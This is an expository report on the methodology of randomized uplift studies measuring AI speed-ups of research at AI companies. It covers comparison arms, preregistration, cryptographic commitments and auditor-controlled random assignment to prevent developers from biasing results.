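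An easier way to gain precision is to use forecasts, as METR did. If researchers estimate each task's hours before the draw, the analysis can remove much of the variation caused by differences in task size. The standard error is multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the logarithms of forecast and actual hours. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls from 0.127 to 0.091, and the interval runs from just above 1 to 1.43. Matching that precision without forecasts would take about 390 tasks, while forecasting takes each researcher a few minutes. The example leaves this gain out, but a real study should collect the forecasts.

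Even 200 tasks can be enough to answer some questions. An interval that ends at 1.54 is good evidence that these tasks don't go twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. But the doubling in Anthropic's warning threshold is relative to the pace before AI began to speed up research, not the pace with last year's model.

### What the comparison with an older model leaves out

A comparison of two models can't measure AI's total contribution, and could miss a large part of it. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that adopting a coding agent raised developers' output far more than moving to a better model did.

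A company could estimate the total speed-up by repeating the study every year and multiplying the results. Three yearly speed-ups of 1.2 make 1.73, but the errors also accumulate. If each study has a standard error of 0.127 on the log scale, the standard error of the summed logs is √3 × 0.127, or about 0.22, so the 95% interval for the total runs from 1.12 to 2.66. Multiplying also assumes that each speed-up applies to the same mix of tasks, whereas some of METR's developers said they attempted different kinds of task once they had agents. And the total is relative to the pre-AI pace only if one study compares the oldest model with no AI, which brings back the problem of developers refusing to work without AI.

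Still, for an AI company the older model is probably the better comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, and some stressed that the comparison arm should match the decision the results will inform. At a company where agents already write much of the code, nobody is deciding whether to go back to coding by hand. Outsiders who want to know whether research is speeding up need to know what the latest models add, and a yearly comparison measures this directly, at least for single tasks.

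### Assigning people, weeks or teams

The draw can assign a tool to a person, a period of time or a team rather than to a single task.

| Design | What it estimates | Main cost | Will staff comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or no AI, by task | Effect of AI on the tasks that people submit | Much slower work on half the tasks | Poorly, because people withhold the tasks AI helps with most |
| AI or no AI, by person | Effect of AI on everything a person does | Half the researchers lose AI for the whole study | Very poorly, because heavy users won't join |
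| AI or no AI, by period | Effect of AI on a day's or week's work | Everyone loses AI some of the time | Partly, but people can postpone tasks |
| Newer or older model, by task | Effect of recent progress in models | Slightly slower work on half the tasks, and upkeep of the old model | Well, unless the gap between the models is very large |
| Newer or older model, on a fixed task | Effect of recent progress on that task | Hours of duplicated work | Well, for about a day |
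| Staggered release of a new model | Effect on a team's whole output | Some teams wait for the model | Well, if the wait is short |

Assigning each researcher, rather than each task, to a tool removes the temptation to withhold single tasks, because each researcher uses the same tool for everything. It also captures changes in which tasks researchers choose to do. METR lists this as a possible redesign, but expects it to lead more people to refuse to take part and to give less precise results.

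Assigning treatment by person reduces precision because one person's tasks tend to resemble one another. Some people are faster than others or take on bigger jobs, so ten tasks from one researcher carry less information than ten tasks from ten researchers. If m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people, assigning by person multiplies the squared standard error by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the example, with ten tasks each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The interval around 1.2 widens to about 0.79 to 1.82, and the company would need 56 researchers instead of twenty to regain the original precision.

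When a study assigns tools by period, each researcher switches between them in a random order, perhaps every week. This compares researchers with themselves, so differences in skill matter less. However, a researcher who expects to get the better tool on Monday can put off a hard task until then. Work can also carry over between periods, for instance when an agent starts a job on Friday with the new model and the researcher fixes its mistakes the next week with the old one. Longer periods reduce this overlap but leave fewer periods to compare.

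Hua's paper is about an accidental experiment of this kind, although the dates were not random. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order switched off Fable 5. Developers who had been using it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to use older models, mostly Opus 4.8, until July 1. According to Pipeline Mag, the amount of work they got merged (accepted into a project) barely changed.

This differs from the speed-up of 1.8 in METR's pilot, but the two studies used different older models and measured different outcomes. Developers who lose a good model may work longer hours to finish the same amount, or their output may depend mostly on how quickly colleagues review it. Measuring only merged work would miss the extra hours, while measuring only hours per task would miss the wait for review. Reporting only one of these outcomes could be quite misleading, so it is worth recording both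 even if the main analysis uses hours.

A staggered release gives a new model to some teams before others. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers this an underused opportunity, since companies often release products in phases anyway and would only have to randomize the order. Nobody has to give up a tool they already have. The comparison also includes the help that teammates give each other, so it comes closer to measuring the effect on the company's pace than a study of single tasks does. Anyone who examines the release later can use the company's access records to check when each team got the model.

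A staggered release is difficult because companies have few teams. If the twenty researchers form four teams and two teams get the model early, there are only six ways to choose those two. Even if the model has no effect, the early teams will be the two fastest one time in six. With eight teams and four early places there are 70 ways, which is much better, but the company must then find eight teams that do comparable work. It must also keep half of them waiting long enough for a difference to appear, perhaps a few weeks, and the next model may be ready by then. A staggered release is probably most useful as a cheap second study at a large company.

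### Keeping the two arms distinct

Even a well-chosen comparison can become less clear once the study is running. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed people mostly from universities and independent research institutions. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so some of their findings apply differently inside one.

Models can change during a study. One practitioner, who ran a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If such an update reaches only some participants, people in the same arm are using different tools. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison may still be valid, but it measures the effect of a model that changed partway through. Outside researchers have to ask the provider for a fixed version, whereas an AI company can freeze the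 models it is testing, along with the instructions and software around them, for the length of the study.

Freezing the models has a drawback, however, because the company may produce a better internal version every few weeks, and researchers assigned to the "newest" model will soon notice that it isn't the newest any more. A short study limits this problem, so a six-week freeze may be tolerable even though a six-month one would not be. The company should also decide whether to run the older model with today's agent software or with the software of a year ago. Using today's software in both arms isolates the effect of the model, but it may put the older model at a disadvantage if engineers have tuned the software for its successor. If each model runs with its original software, the study measures a year of progress in the whole system.

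People's skill changes too. The practitioner from the AI company expected a complete novice to show little uplift at first and much more after six months of learning. Researchers at an AI company are hardly novices, but they may have had a year to learn to use the older model and only days with the new one. A study that starts on the day of release would then underestimate what the new model can do for them. Two weeks of practice before the first task would help, as would a refresher on the older model for anyone who has stopped using it. Random assignment by task keeps the better users from being concentrated in one arm, but the estimate still depends on the skills people had that month. If the study is repeated next year, it will measure the combined effect of better models and more practiced users.

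Leakage between the arms is harder to prevent. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, where people in the comparison arm use the restricted tool directly, from spillovers, where its benefits reach them indirectly. In the example, researchers may be tempted to use the wrong model because they all have access to both and may have tasks in both arms on the same afternoon. If they use the newest model, without reporting it, for all the work on 20% of the tasks assigned to the older one, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth on the log scale, and a true speed-up of 1.2 is measured as 1.16.

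The practitioners suggested monitoring use in the comparison arm, blocking the restricted tools and offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An AI company can do the first two unusually well because every request to an internal model passes through its own servers. It can require a task number with each request and block the newest model on tasks assigned to an older one. A researcher could still open a second window and enter another task's number, so an amnesty is still useful.

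Spillovers can happen even when researchers follow the study's rules. For example, a researcher might use the newest model to write a better testing tool that the whole office adopts, or take an approach the newest model suggested and reuse it in a task assigned to the older model. Both make the older model's tasks faster and the measured speed-up smaller. Some practitioners recommended physically separating the groups, but this is hardly possible among colleagues who share a codebase. The company can reduce spillovers by asking researchers to submit tasks that don't depend on one another, and by assigning closely linked tasks to the same arm as a block, though this makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

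Enthusiasm for one of the tools can also skew the results, and practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that hiding the treatment from participants is often infeasible in AI studies. It is impossible when one arm has no AI. When the study compares two models, the company can hide their names, and some researchers may not be able to tell which one they have on short tasks. Many will guess within minutes, so the study should ask them at the end of each task which model they think they used and record the answers. It is easier to hide the model from the people who judge whether a task is finished. Doing so matters because hours per task are a poor measure if researchers accept sloppier work from one of the models, and some of METR's developers said the quality of their code differed depending on whether they had used AI.

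## Registering hypotheses and analyses in advance

Even if the study of 200 tasks goes well, with both models frozen and little leakage between the arms, there are many defensible ways to calculate a speed-up from the records. An analyst could drop tasks that took under ten minutes, leave out researchers who joined last month, adjust for the forecasts, or count merged work instead of hours. In METR's assessment at Anthropic, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices of this general kind.

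If the newest model has no effect, a single analysis tested at the 5% level still has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false positive, in one direction or the other. With ten independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Ten analyses of the same 200 tasks share most of their data, so the real chance is lower than 40% but still well above 5%.

The choice of analysis also matters when the effect is real. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.2, and ten analyses of the example study each have the usual standard error of 0.127, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with one another. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 1.31 and the lowest about 1.10.

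A developer that wants a low figure can instead choose a noisy outcome or a small sample. If it measures calendar days per task instead of active hours, the standard deviation might be 1.3 instead of 0.9, and the interval around an estimate of 1.2 would widen from 0.94–1.54 to 0.84–1.72. If it still measures active hours but runs only 60 tasks, the interval becomes 0.76–1.89, and the chance of clearly detecting the speed-up falls from 30% to 12%. Preregistration lets the auditor see how weak a study will be while there is still time to object, though it doesn't rule out a weak study.

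### The dispute over OpenAI's biological-threat study

These questions are hard to settle once the data are in, as an argument from 2024 shows. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 50 biology experts and 50 students each attempted five tasks about making biological threats. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

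A result is statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, falls below a threshold, usually 5%. OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to limit false positives. The study had five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty), five tasks and two groups. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, a result needed a p-value below 0.1% to be significant. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

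Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called that footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction is meant for searching many unrelated measures without a prior hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had underreported a risk, probably by accident. He wanted a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test without the correction.

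There are also arguments in OpenAI's favor. Studies that report many comparisons normally correct for them, and such corrections are meant to discourage choosing a measure like total accuracy after learning that it comes out significant. OpenAI also disclosed the uncorrected result and interpreted its data as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts. It warned that standard methods aim to prevent false positives, although a false negative may do much more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous. But the correction changed the headline result. Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without it, the results would have marked the chatbot as a potential aid to people who want to make biological threats.

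Marcus probably had the better argument about which test fits the question, but he made it after seeing the results. OpenAI's correction would have been more credible if the company had announced it before anyone saw the scores. If OpenAI had publicly named experts' total accuracy as its one primary outcome before the first session, it would have needed no correction and left much less to dispute.

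### Does registration change results?

Medicine has the longest experience with registering trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) reported a benefit on their primary outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only 2 (8%) reported such a benefit.

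Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the same years, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. The registered trials themselves provide stronger evidence that registration matters. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one, so almost half could have reported a success if the investigators had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards.

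*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* also found favorable results more often in unregistered trials (31 of 35, or 89%) than in registered ones (251 of 390, or 64%), using more recent medical trials. The unregistered group is small, and researchers who don't register may differ in other ways, so this is only modest evidence that registration explains the difference.

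Registration does little if nobody compares the published results with the registered plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change, but 58 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added a total of 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

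Some of the 58 trials had only minor discrepancies, so the figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Thirteen trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is much harder to excuse. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Uplift studies should therefore not rely on volunteers and editors to compare the registered plan with the report. Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours to check a medical trial, so the auditor can easily check an uplift study in the same way and publish the comparison with the result.

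The content of the registration also matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomized trials in 15 economics journals. Of these articles, 83 reported on registered trials, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan. The researchers looked for a suspicious number of results just past the threshold for significance, a sign that authors tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

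Registration alone made no detectable difference. However, of the results close to the 5% significance threshold, the share that were just significant was about 10 percentage points lower in registered trials with an analysis plan than in those without one. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as other results when a trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it had none.

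This evidence for analysis plans is encouraging but not strong. Brodeur and colleagues did not plan this part of their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Trials with a plan also did no better near the 5% threshold than trials that had never registered, which may be because different kinds of researchers choose to register. There is stronger evidence that many registrations are too vague to restrict anyone. Some economists registered outcomes as broad as "health outcomes", and about a third of the estimates in the registered articles used outcomes that the registration had not mentioned.

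### What to fix in advance

The registration of an uplift study should be specific enough that two analysts following it independently would get the same estimate from the same data. It should specify the quantity the study estimates, the eligible people and tasks, one primary outcome, the rules for handling exclusions and missing data, the stopping rule, the analysis code, and what each possible result would mean.

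Defining the quantity to be measured includes deciding whose results count. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with or without AI models. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Whether the result is statistically significant therefore depends on whether the analysis includes the people who missed more sessions. The researchers had specified beforehand that the main analysis would include everyone they randomized.

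They had also registered a different primary outcome, completing a sequence of three core tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group completed all three. The researchers reported this result first and the cell culture result after it. Without the registration, readers would have had to wonder whether the researchers chose that order before or after seeing the data.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for AI uplift trials, including the need for a single primary outcome. The guidelines draw on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Under them, researchers should state the expected direction and size of the effect before collecting data, register every rule for excluding participants, and keep the same scoring criteria throughout. An independent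 party should also confirm that the registration was complete and dated before data collection, a job that suits the auditor. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may struggle with the cost, though an AI company should be able to afford it. A more serious limitation, which they also acknowledge, is that nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

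The stopping rule prevents the developer from ending the study when the results suit it. If analysts test the data after every 50 tasks, up to four times, and stop as soon as they find a significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 13%. A developer that prefers an unclear result can stop early, while the confidence interval is still wide.

Writing the analysis plan as runnable code exposes gaps that are easy to miss in prose. For instance, the example study uses the logarithm of active human hours, but the newest model may finish some tasks with no human time, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Dropping those tasks would remove the new model's greatest successes. If the auditor runs the code on invented data before the study, the program will fail on the first zero, and the parties can agree on a minimum time before anyone knows whom it will favor.

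### How much evidence to demand

Researchers disagree about what should count as a convincing result. Kelly and colleagues propose requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early studies set precedents and false positives would be harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats missing a danger as a worse error than a false positive. It keeps the 5% threshold but asks for enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. It also recommends publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values when a study tests several hypotheses, since a strict correction can hide a risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and argues for a detailed description of how people work with the AI system.

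Either of the first two standards would require a large number of tasks in the example study. Detecting a speed-up of 1.2 at the 0.005 level, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 1,300 tasks. Keeping the 5% threshold and raising the chance of success to 95% takes nearly as many. With only 200 tasks, the stricter threshold would leave an 8% chance of detecting the speed-up, which would give a developer that wants to report "no significant effect" a reason to adopt it.

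Description is useful for understanding why a model helps, so the study should keep its chat logs and interview some participants. But a company that claims a speed-up of a particular size needs a number that outsiders can check. The best compromise is probably to treat the estimate and its confidence interval as the main result and to agree before the study how to read the interval, so that both parties know which conclusions the study could support.

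### A registration for the example study

A short registration might read as follows.

| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The newest internal model shortens research tasks compared with a model one year older. The developer and the auditor each attach a forecast of the speed-up. |
| Quantity | The ratio of typical active human hours per task with the older model to typical hours with the newest one. Every task counts in the arm to which the auditor assigned it, whichever model the researcher used. |
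| People and tasks | Twenty researchers, listed by staff number, each submit ten tasks from their planned work before assignment. Each task has a written test of completion. |
| Primary outcome | Active human hours per task, from the timing logs. All other outcomes are secondary. |
| Exclusions | None after assignment. |
| Missing data | The main estimate uses all tasks with a recorded time. The code also recalculates it with very short and very long times in place of the missing ones. |
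| Stopping rule | The study ends when the researchers have finished all 200 tasks, or after six weeks if that comes first. Nobody compares the arms before then. |
| Code | The attached script computes the difference in average log hours and its 95% confidence interval. It counts any time under three minutes as three minutes. |
| Meaning | If the whole interval is above 1, the newest model speeds up these tasks. If the whole interval is below 1.5, a speed-up of 1.5 or more is unlikely. If the interval contains both 1 and 1.5, the study is inconclusive, and the developer will not cite it as evidence of a small effect. |

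The figure of 1.5 reflects a judgment about how large a yearly speed-up would have to be to matter, and the parties should give their reasons for it. They can then calculate the chance of each result. If the true speed-up is 1.2, the study has a 30% chance of showing that the newest model helps, a 42% chance of showing that a speed-up of 1.5 is unlikely, and a 28% chance of showing neither. Given these odds, an auditor might well ask for more tasks. With 800 tasks, the interval would be too narrow to contain both 1 and 1.5, so the study would reach at least one of these two conclusions.

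The forecasts take very little effort to collect, and they stop people from claiming afterwards that they already knew the answer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. In a METR post, one of the trial's organizers calls such predictions a very useful reference point and reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

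### When the models change faster than the plan

The obvious objection to preregistration is that AI changes too quickly for it. According to the same METR post, companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. A plan that an AI company writes in January may specify a model that few people still use by March, and researchers who must follow the plan would then be answering an outdated question.

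Some of the problem disappears if the plan describes the models by their role. "The newest model available to most research staff on the day the study starts" stays accurate whatever the company releases in the meantime. The METR post suggests running trials perhaps twice a year instead of one for every release, and a company that did this could reuse most of the plan each time.

The parties can add dated amendments for changes that nobody foresaw. During their trial, Hong and colleagues gave the AI group new models as they came out. They also replaced one statistical test because too few people had completed the core tasks for it to work. After the laboratory work had ended, they lowered the standard for success in virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach it. Lowering a standard so late would normally look terrible, but the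 researchers did it before they learned which participants had used AI, and they disclosed it, so readers can see that they had no way of knowing which group would benefit.

An AI company can rarely hide fully which model each participant is using, and by the third week managers may have a fair idea of which arm is ahead. Any amendment to the plan should therefore be dated, explain the change and list everyone who had seen any results, and the auditor should publish the estimate under both the original and the amended plan. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting both versions whenever a measure changes during a study. The amendment hardly matters if the two estimates are close, but if they are far apart, readers should probably give more weight to the one from the original plan.

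Researchers who register a plan can still explore the data afterwards. They might find something they hadn't planned to test, such as that the newest model helps a lot with debugging and not at all with writing. They should report such findings under a separate heading as exploratory, and test them properly in the next study. Hong and colleagues, for example, labelled as post-hoc an analysis that pooled all their tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

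### Registering in secret

Public registries such as the Open Science Framework let anyone read a study's plan before the study begins. An AI company will often refuse to publish its plan that early, since the plan may reveal the existence of an unreleased model or its researchers' current projects. The company can instead keep the plan secret for a while and still prove later that nobody changed it.

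First, the developer deposits the complete registration, including the code, with the auditor. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes offer a similar service for sensitive studies, with restricted access and an independent review of the methods before data collection. An institute would be a good place to keep a second copy, in case readers suspect that the auditor is too friendly with the company.

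Then the developer publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint (or hash) of the document. The standard program SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The string reveals nothing useful about the plan, provided that the developer adds a long random password to the file. Without a password in the file, a rival who suspected what the plan contained could hash a few thousand likely versions and check for a match.

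When the study ends, the developer releases the file and the password. Anyone can then compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the published one. If part of the plan must remain secret, such as the task descriptions, the developer can put that part in a separate file with its own fingerprint from the start. It can then release the analysis plan and code while the auditor keeps the secret file.

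A commitment proves only that the plan existed by the date its fingerprint was published. The developer could have already collected the data and written the plan to fit. The auditor can prevent this by assigning the first task only after the fingerprint is public, so that no outcomes can exist when the developer commits to the plan. The auditor can also commit to the random seed used for the assignment in the same way.

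A developer could cheat more easily by committing to ten different plans for the same study, each with a different primary outcome, and later opening only the one that gave the most favorable result. A commitment alone cannot prevent this, because everything the developer released would be authentic. The defense is to allow only one commitment per study and publish a list of all the studies.

### A numbered list of every study

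The auditor's public list can be simple. When a company registers a study, the auditor gives it the next number and lists the registration date, the fingerprint of the plan, the date results are due, and the study's status. None of this reveals what the study is about, but if studies 6 and 8 have results and study 7 is a year overdue, readers will know to ask the company about study 7.

Suppose a developer runs five studies like the example, each with a true speed-up of 1.2. It will typically report about 1.39 if it publishes only the highest estimate, and about 1.03 if it publishes only the lowest. In either case, the published study could follow its registered plan exactly, and an audit of that study alone would find nothing wrong. If the developer publishes all five, an analyst can combine them into an estimate near 1.2 with an interval from about 1.07 to 1.34, which is much more precise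 than any single study could provide.

Kaplan and Irvin used government grant records to identify 84 heart trials, and found that 10 had never published their main results. They would have found none of those 10 by searching the journals alone.

Published studies can still leave out outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues cite an analysis by Franco and colleagues of social science experiments whose original questionnaires are on file. About 40% of the studies left out some of their experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of their outcomes. The entry for each finished uplift study should therefore link to the released plan and give a result for every arm and outcome in it, even if most results get only a line in an appendix.

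The developer and auditor also have to agree on what counts as a study, because otherwise the developer can relabel a disappointing study as a pilot. A workable rule is that the developer must register any comparison, however small, in which it assigns models to people or tasks to measure the models' effect on work. It can call a comparison a pilot if it only tests the timing software, but it must apply that label before collecting data and promise not to publish the speed-up as a finding.

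## Having the auditor assign the treatment

A registered plan fixes how to compare the two arms, but a developer that controls the draw can still influence which tasks end up in each one. The auditor can take the draw out of the developer's hands by running a small web service that assigns each task in this order:

1. The researcher submits a description of the task, a test of completion and an estimate of the active hours it will take. From then on, nobody can edit the entry.
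2. The auditor's service numbers the entry, records the time and returns a signed receipt.
3. The service draws the arm.
4. When the researcher is ready to start, the service sends the arm to the researcher and to the developer's access system.
5. The access system opens the assigned model for that task and blocks the other one.
6. The developer and the auditor each enter the assignment in a signed log and keep their own copy.

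The researcher has to estimate a task's hours before the auditor draws its treatment. A researcher who already knew the task would go to the newest model would probably estimate fewer hours, and adjusting for the estimates would then remove part of the real effect.

The auditor's service needs very little confidential information. The task description can stay on the developer's servers if the service receives its cryptographic fingerprint, which the auditor can later use to check that nobody rewrote the description. A digital signature shows who made each log entry, because only the holder of a private key can produce it. If each entry also contains the fingerprint of the one before, deleting an assignment breaks the chain from that point on. Both sides hold a copy of the log, so neither can change it unnoticed.

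### Why nobody may know the next assignment

Assignment is concealed if the people who choose and submit tasks cannot tell which arm comes next. Blinding hides the arm after assignment, which is often impossible when researchers can recognize the models. Concealment, however, is always possible, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main reporting guideline for medical trials.

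Suppose a researcher always has two tasks ready and can predict half of the variance in their log hours. The researcher submits the task that looks shorter when the next task will get the newest model, and the one that looks longer when it will get the older model. The other task never enters the study. The predictable part of the log hours has a standard deviation of 0.64. On average, the longer-looking of two tasks is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the shorter-looking one is equally far below it. The arms' expected log hours therefore differ by 2 × 0.56 × 0.64, or about 0.72, before anyone starts work. If everyone did this, a true speed-up of 1.2 would appear as about 2.5. If researchers did it for only one task in ten, it would appear as about 1.29.

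Researchers can bias a study without intending to cheat. Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson (2016), in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, reviewed three studies of medical staff who worked out or tried to predict assignments. Some wanted the best care for a particular patient, and others wanted the trial to show that a treatment worked. An AI researcher with a deadline may likewise save the hardest job for the better model, which would make that model look worse than it is. In one of the three studies, 4 of 25 clinicians and nurses admitted to trying to predict assignments. In another, about half of more than 400 workshop participants recalled a case of someone deciphering assignments. These are informal recollections, so the true frequency is unclear.

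Staff held sealed envelopes up to the light, but central offices also failed, for example by giving out several assignments at once. The auditor's service could easily make the same mistake by showing researchers a whole week of assignments in advance. It should release one assignment at a time, and only after the task is locked.

The best-known estimate of the bias from poor concealment comes from *Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz et al., 1995), which examined 250 trials in pregnancy and childbirth. Compared with trials that had adequate concealment, those with inadequate concealment exaggerated the treatment's effect by 41%, and those with unclear reports of concealment exaggerated it by 30%. These percentages refer to odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in the two arms, so a useless treatment in a badly concealed trial would appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 41%.

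Later research confirmed the bias but found it much smaller on average. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in randomized trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) put the exaggeration at 10% overall and 20% for subjective outcomes, with little sign of it for deaths and other objective outcomes. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 41 studies of such biases and estimated it at 8%, with an interval from 3% to 12%.

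Biases that run in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* (2014) describes an overview of seven reviews that compared randomized trials with trials using some other method of assignment. Six found no statistically significant difference. Effects looked larger with proper randomization in three of these six reviews and smaller in the other three.

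So 41% is probably too high as a general figure. But the medical averages may understate the risk in an uplift study, because the researcher has more control than a doctor does. The same person chooses the tasks, does the work and decides when to stop timing it.

### How blocks give assignments away

Researchers who cannot see the next assignment may still be able to work it out. Many trials use blocking to keep the arms equal in size. In blocks of four, each set of four consecutive tasks includes two for each model, in random order. If the first two tasks both go to the newest model, the next two must go to the older one. After the first assignment in a block, the other model has a two-thirds chance of coming next, and anyone who knows the first three assignments can always work out the fourth. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, calculate that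 someone who sees one arm ahead by one task can guess the next assignment correctly 83% of the time.

The table shows what happens if researchers see every assignment in the block, always guess that the next one will be to the arm with fewer assignments so far, and use that guess to choose between two ready tasks, as described above.

| Block size | Assignments known for certain | Correct guesses | Measured speed-up if the true one is 1.2 |
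|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 1.72 |
| 4 | 33% | 71% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 17% | 65% | 1.50 |
| 200 (one shuffle of the whole study) | 1% | 54% | 1.27 |
| No blocks (a coin flip per task) | 0% | 50% | 1.20 |

Few researchers would go to this much trouble, but it is a real risk. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 179 unblinded trials in which subversion of the random assignment was associated with small blocks.

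Coin flips remove the problem with little loss of precision. With 200 flips, the larger arm will have at most 114 tasks about 19 times out of 20. A split of 114 to 86 raises the standard error only to 0.129, from 0.127 with an even split. Medical practice is a poor guide here, since Kahan and colleagues found that only 4 of 152 trials without full blinding reported using this method.

Stratification means randomizing separately within each group of similar tasks, such as those estimated to take more or less than four hours. It gives both arms a similar mix of tasks, but only with some form of blocking within each group. Stratifying by researcher has everyone do five tasks with each model, so differences in skill cancel out. However, researchers see all their own assignments, so after nine tasks they know which model they will use for the tenth. Kahan and colleagues describe the same problem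 in trials that stratify by hospital and recommend adjusting for the hospital in the analysis instead.

The example study can avoid this problem because each researcher submits all ten tasks before the draw. As long as the service assigns an arm to each task rather than to each place in the queue, a researcher who correctly guesses an assignment can't change which task gets it. The auditor can then safely stratify by researcher, which also produces the planned 100 tasks per arm.

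A study that accepts new tasks as they arise should assign them by coin flips or one large shuffle across the company. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, recommends keeping the details of any blocks in a separate document, which the auditor can hold as a secret part of the registration.

### Trying 20 seeds and keeping the best

A program generates the whole assignment from one number, the seed, so anyone with the seed and the task list can reproduce the assignment. A developer that runs the program itself can try one seed after another and look at each resulting assignment before work begins.

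Suppose the developer has the 200 locked tasks and knows features of them, such as the researchers' estimates, that explain half the variance in log hours. Any draw will give one arm somewhat easier tasks by chance. The standard error of 0.127 reflects all the differences between tasks, and the predictable half of the variance contributes 0.127 × √0.5, or about 0.09. The developer tries 20 seeds and keeps the one that gives the newest model the easiest tasks. The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

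1.87 × 0.09 ≈ 0.17 log units

This makes a true speed-up of 1.2 appear to be about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.82. The chance that the interval lies entirely above 1 rises from 30% to about 84%. A developer that wants a low figure for its risk report can keep the opposite seed and will typically measure about 1.01.

The auditor would struggle to prove this afterwards, because about one in 16 honest draws is at least this uneven in one direction or the other. A developer who tried 1,000 seeds, which takes seconds, could turn 1.2 into about 1.61, but only about one in 800 honest draws is that uneven.

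A registered adjustment for the known features removes most of the gain from choosing the seed. The analysis compares tasks with similar estimates, usually through a regression, as Becker and colleagues did in METR's first trial. If the chosen seed gave the newest model tasks that were already expected to take 0.17 log units less time, the regression subtracts that 0.17 and the expected result returns to 1.2. The standard error also falls, to about 0.09. The sample registration compares plain averages, so the auditor should ask for this adjustment before the study starts. Otherwise, the developer could influence the result by deciding afterwards whether to adjust.

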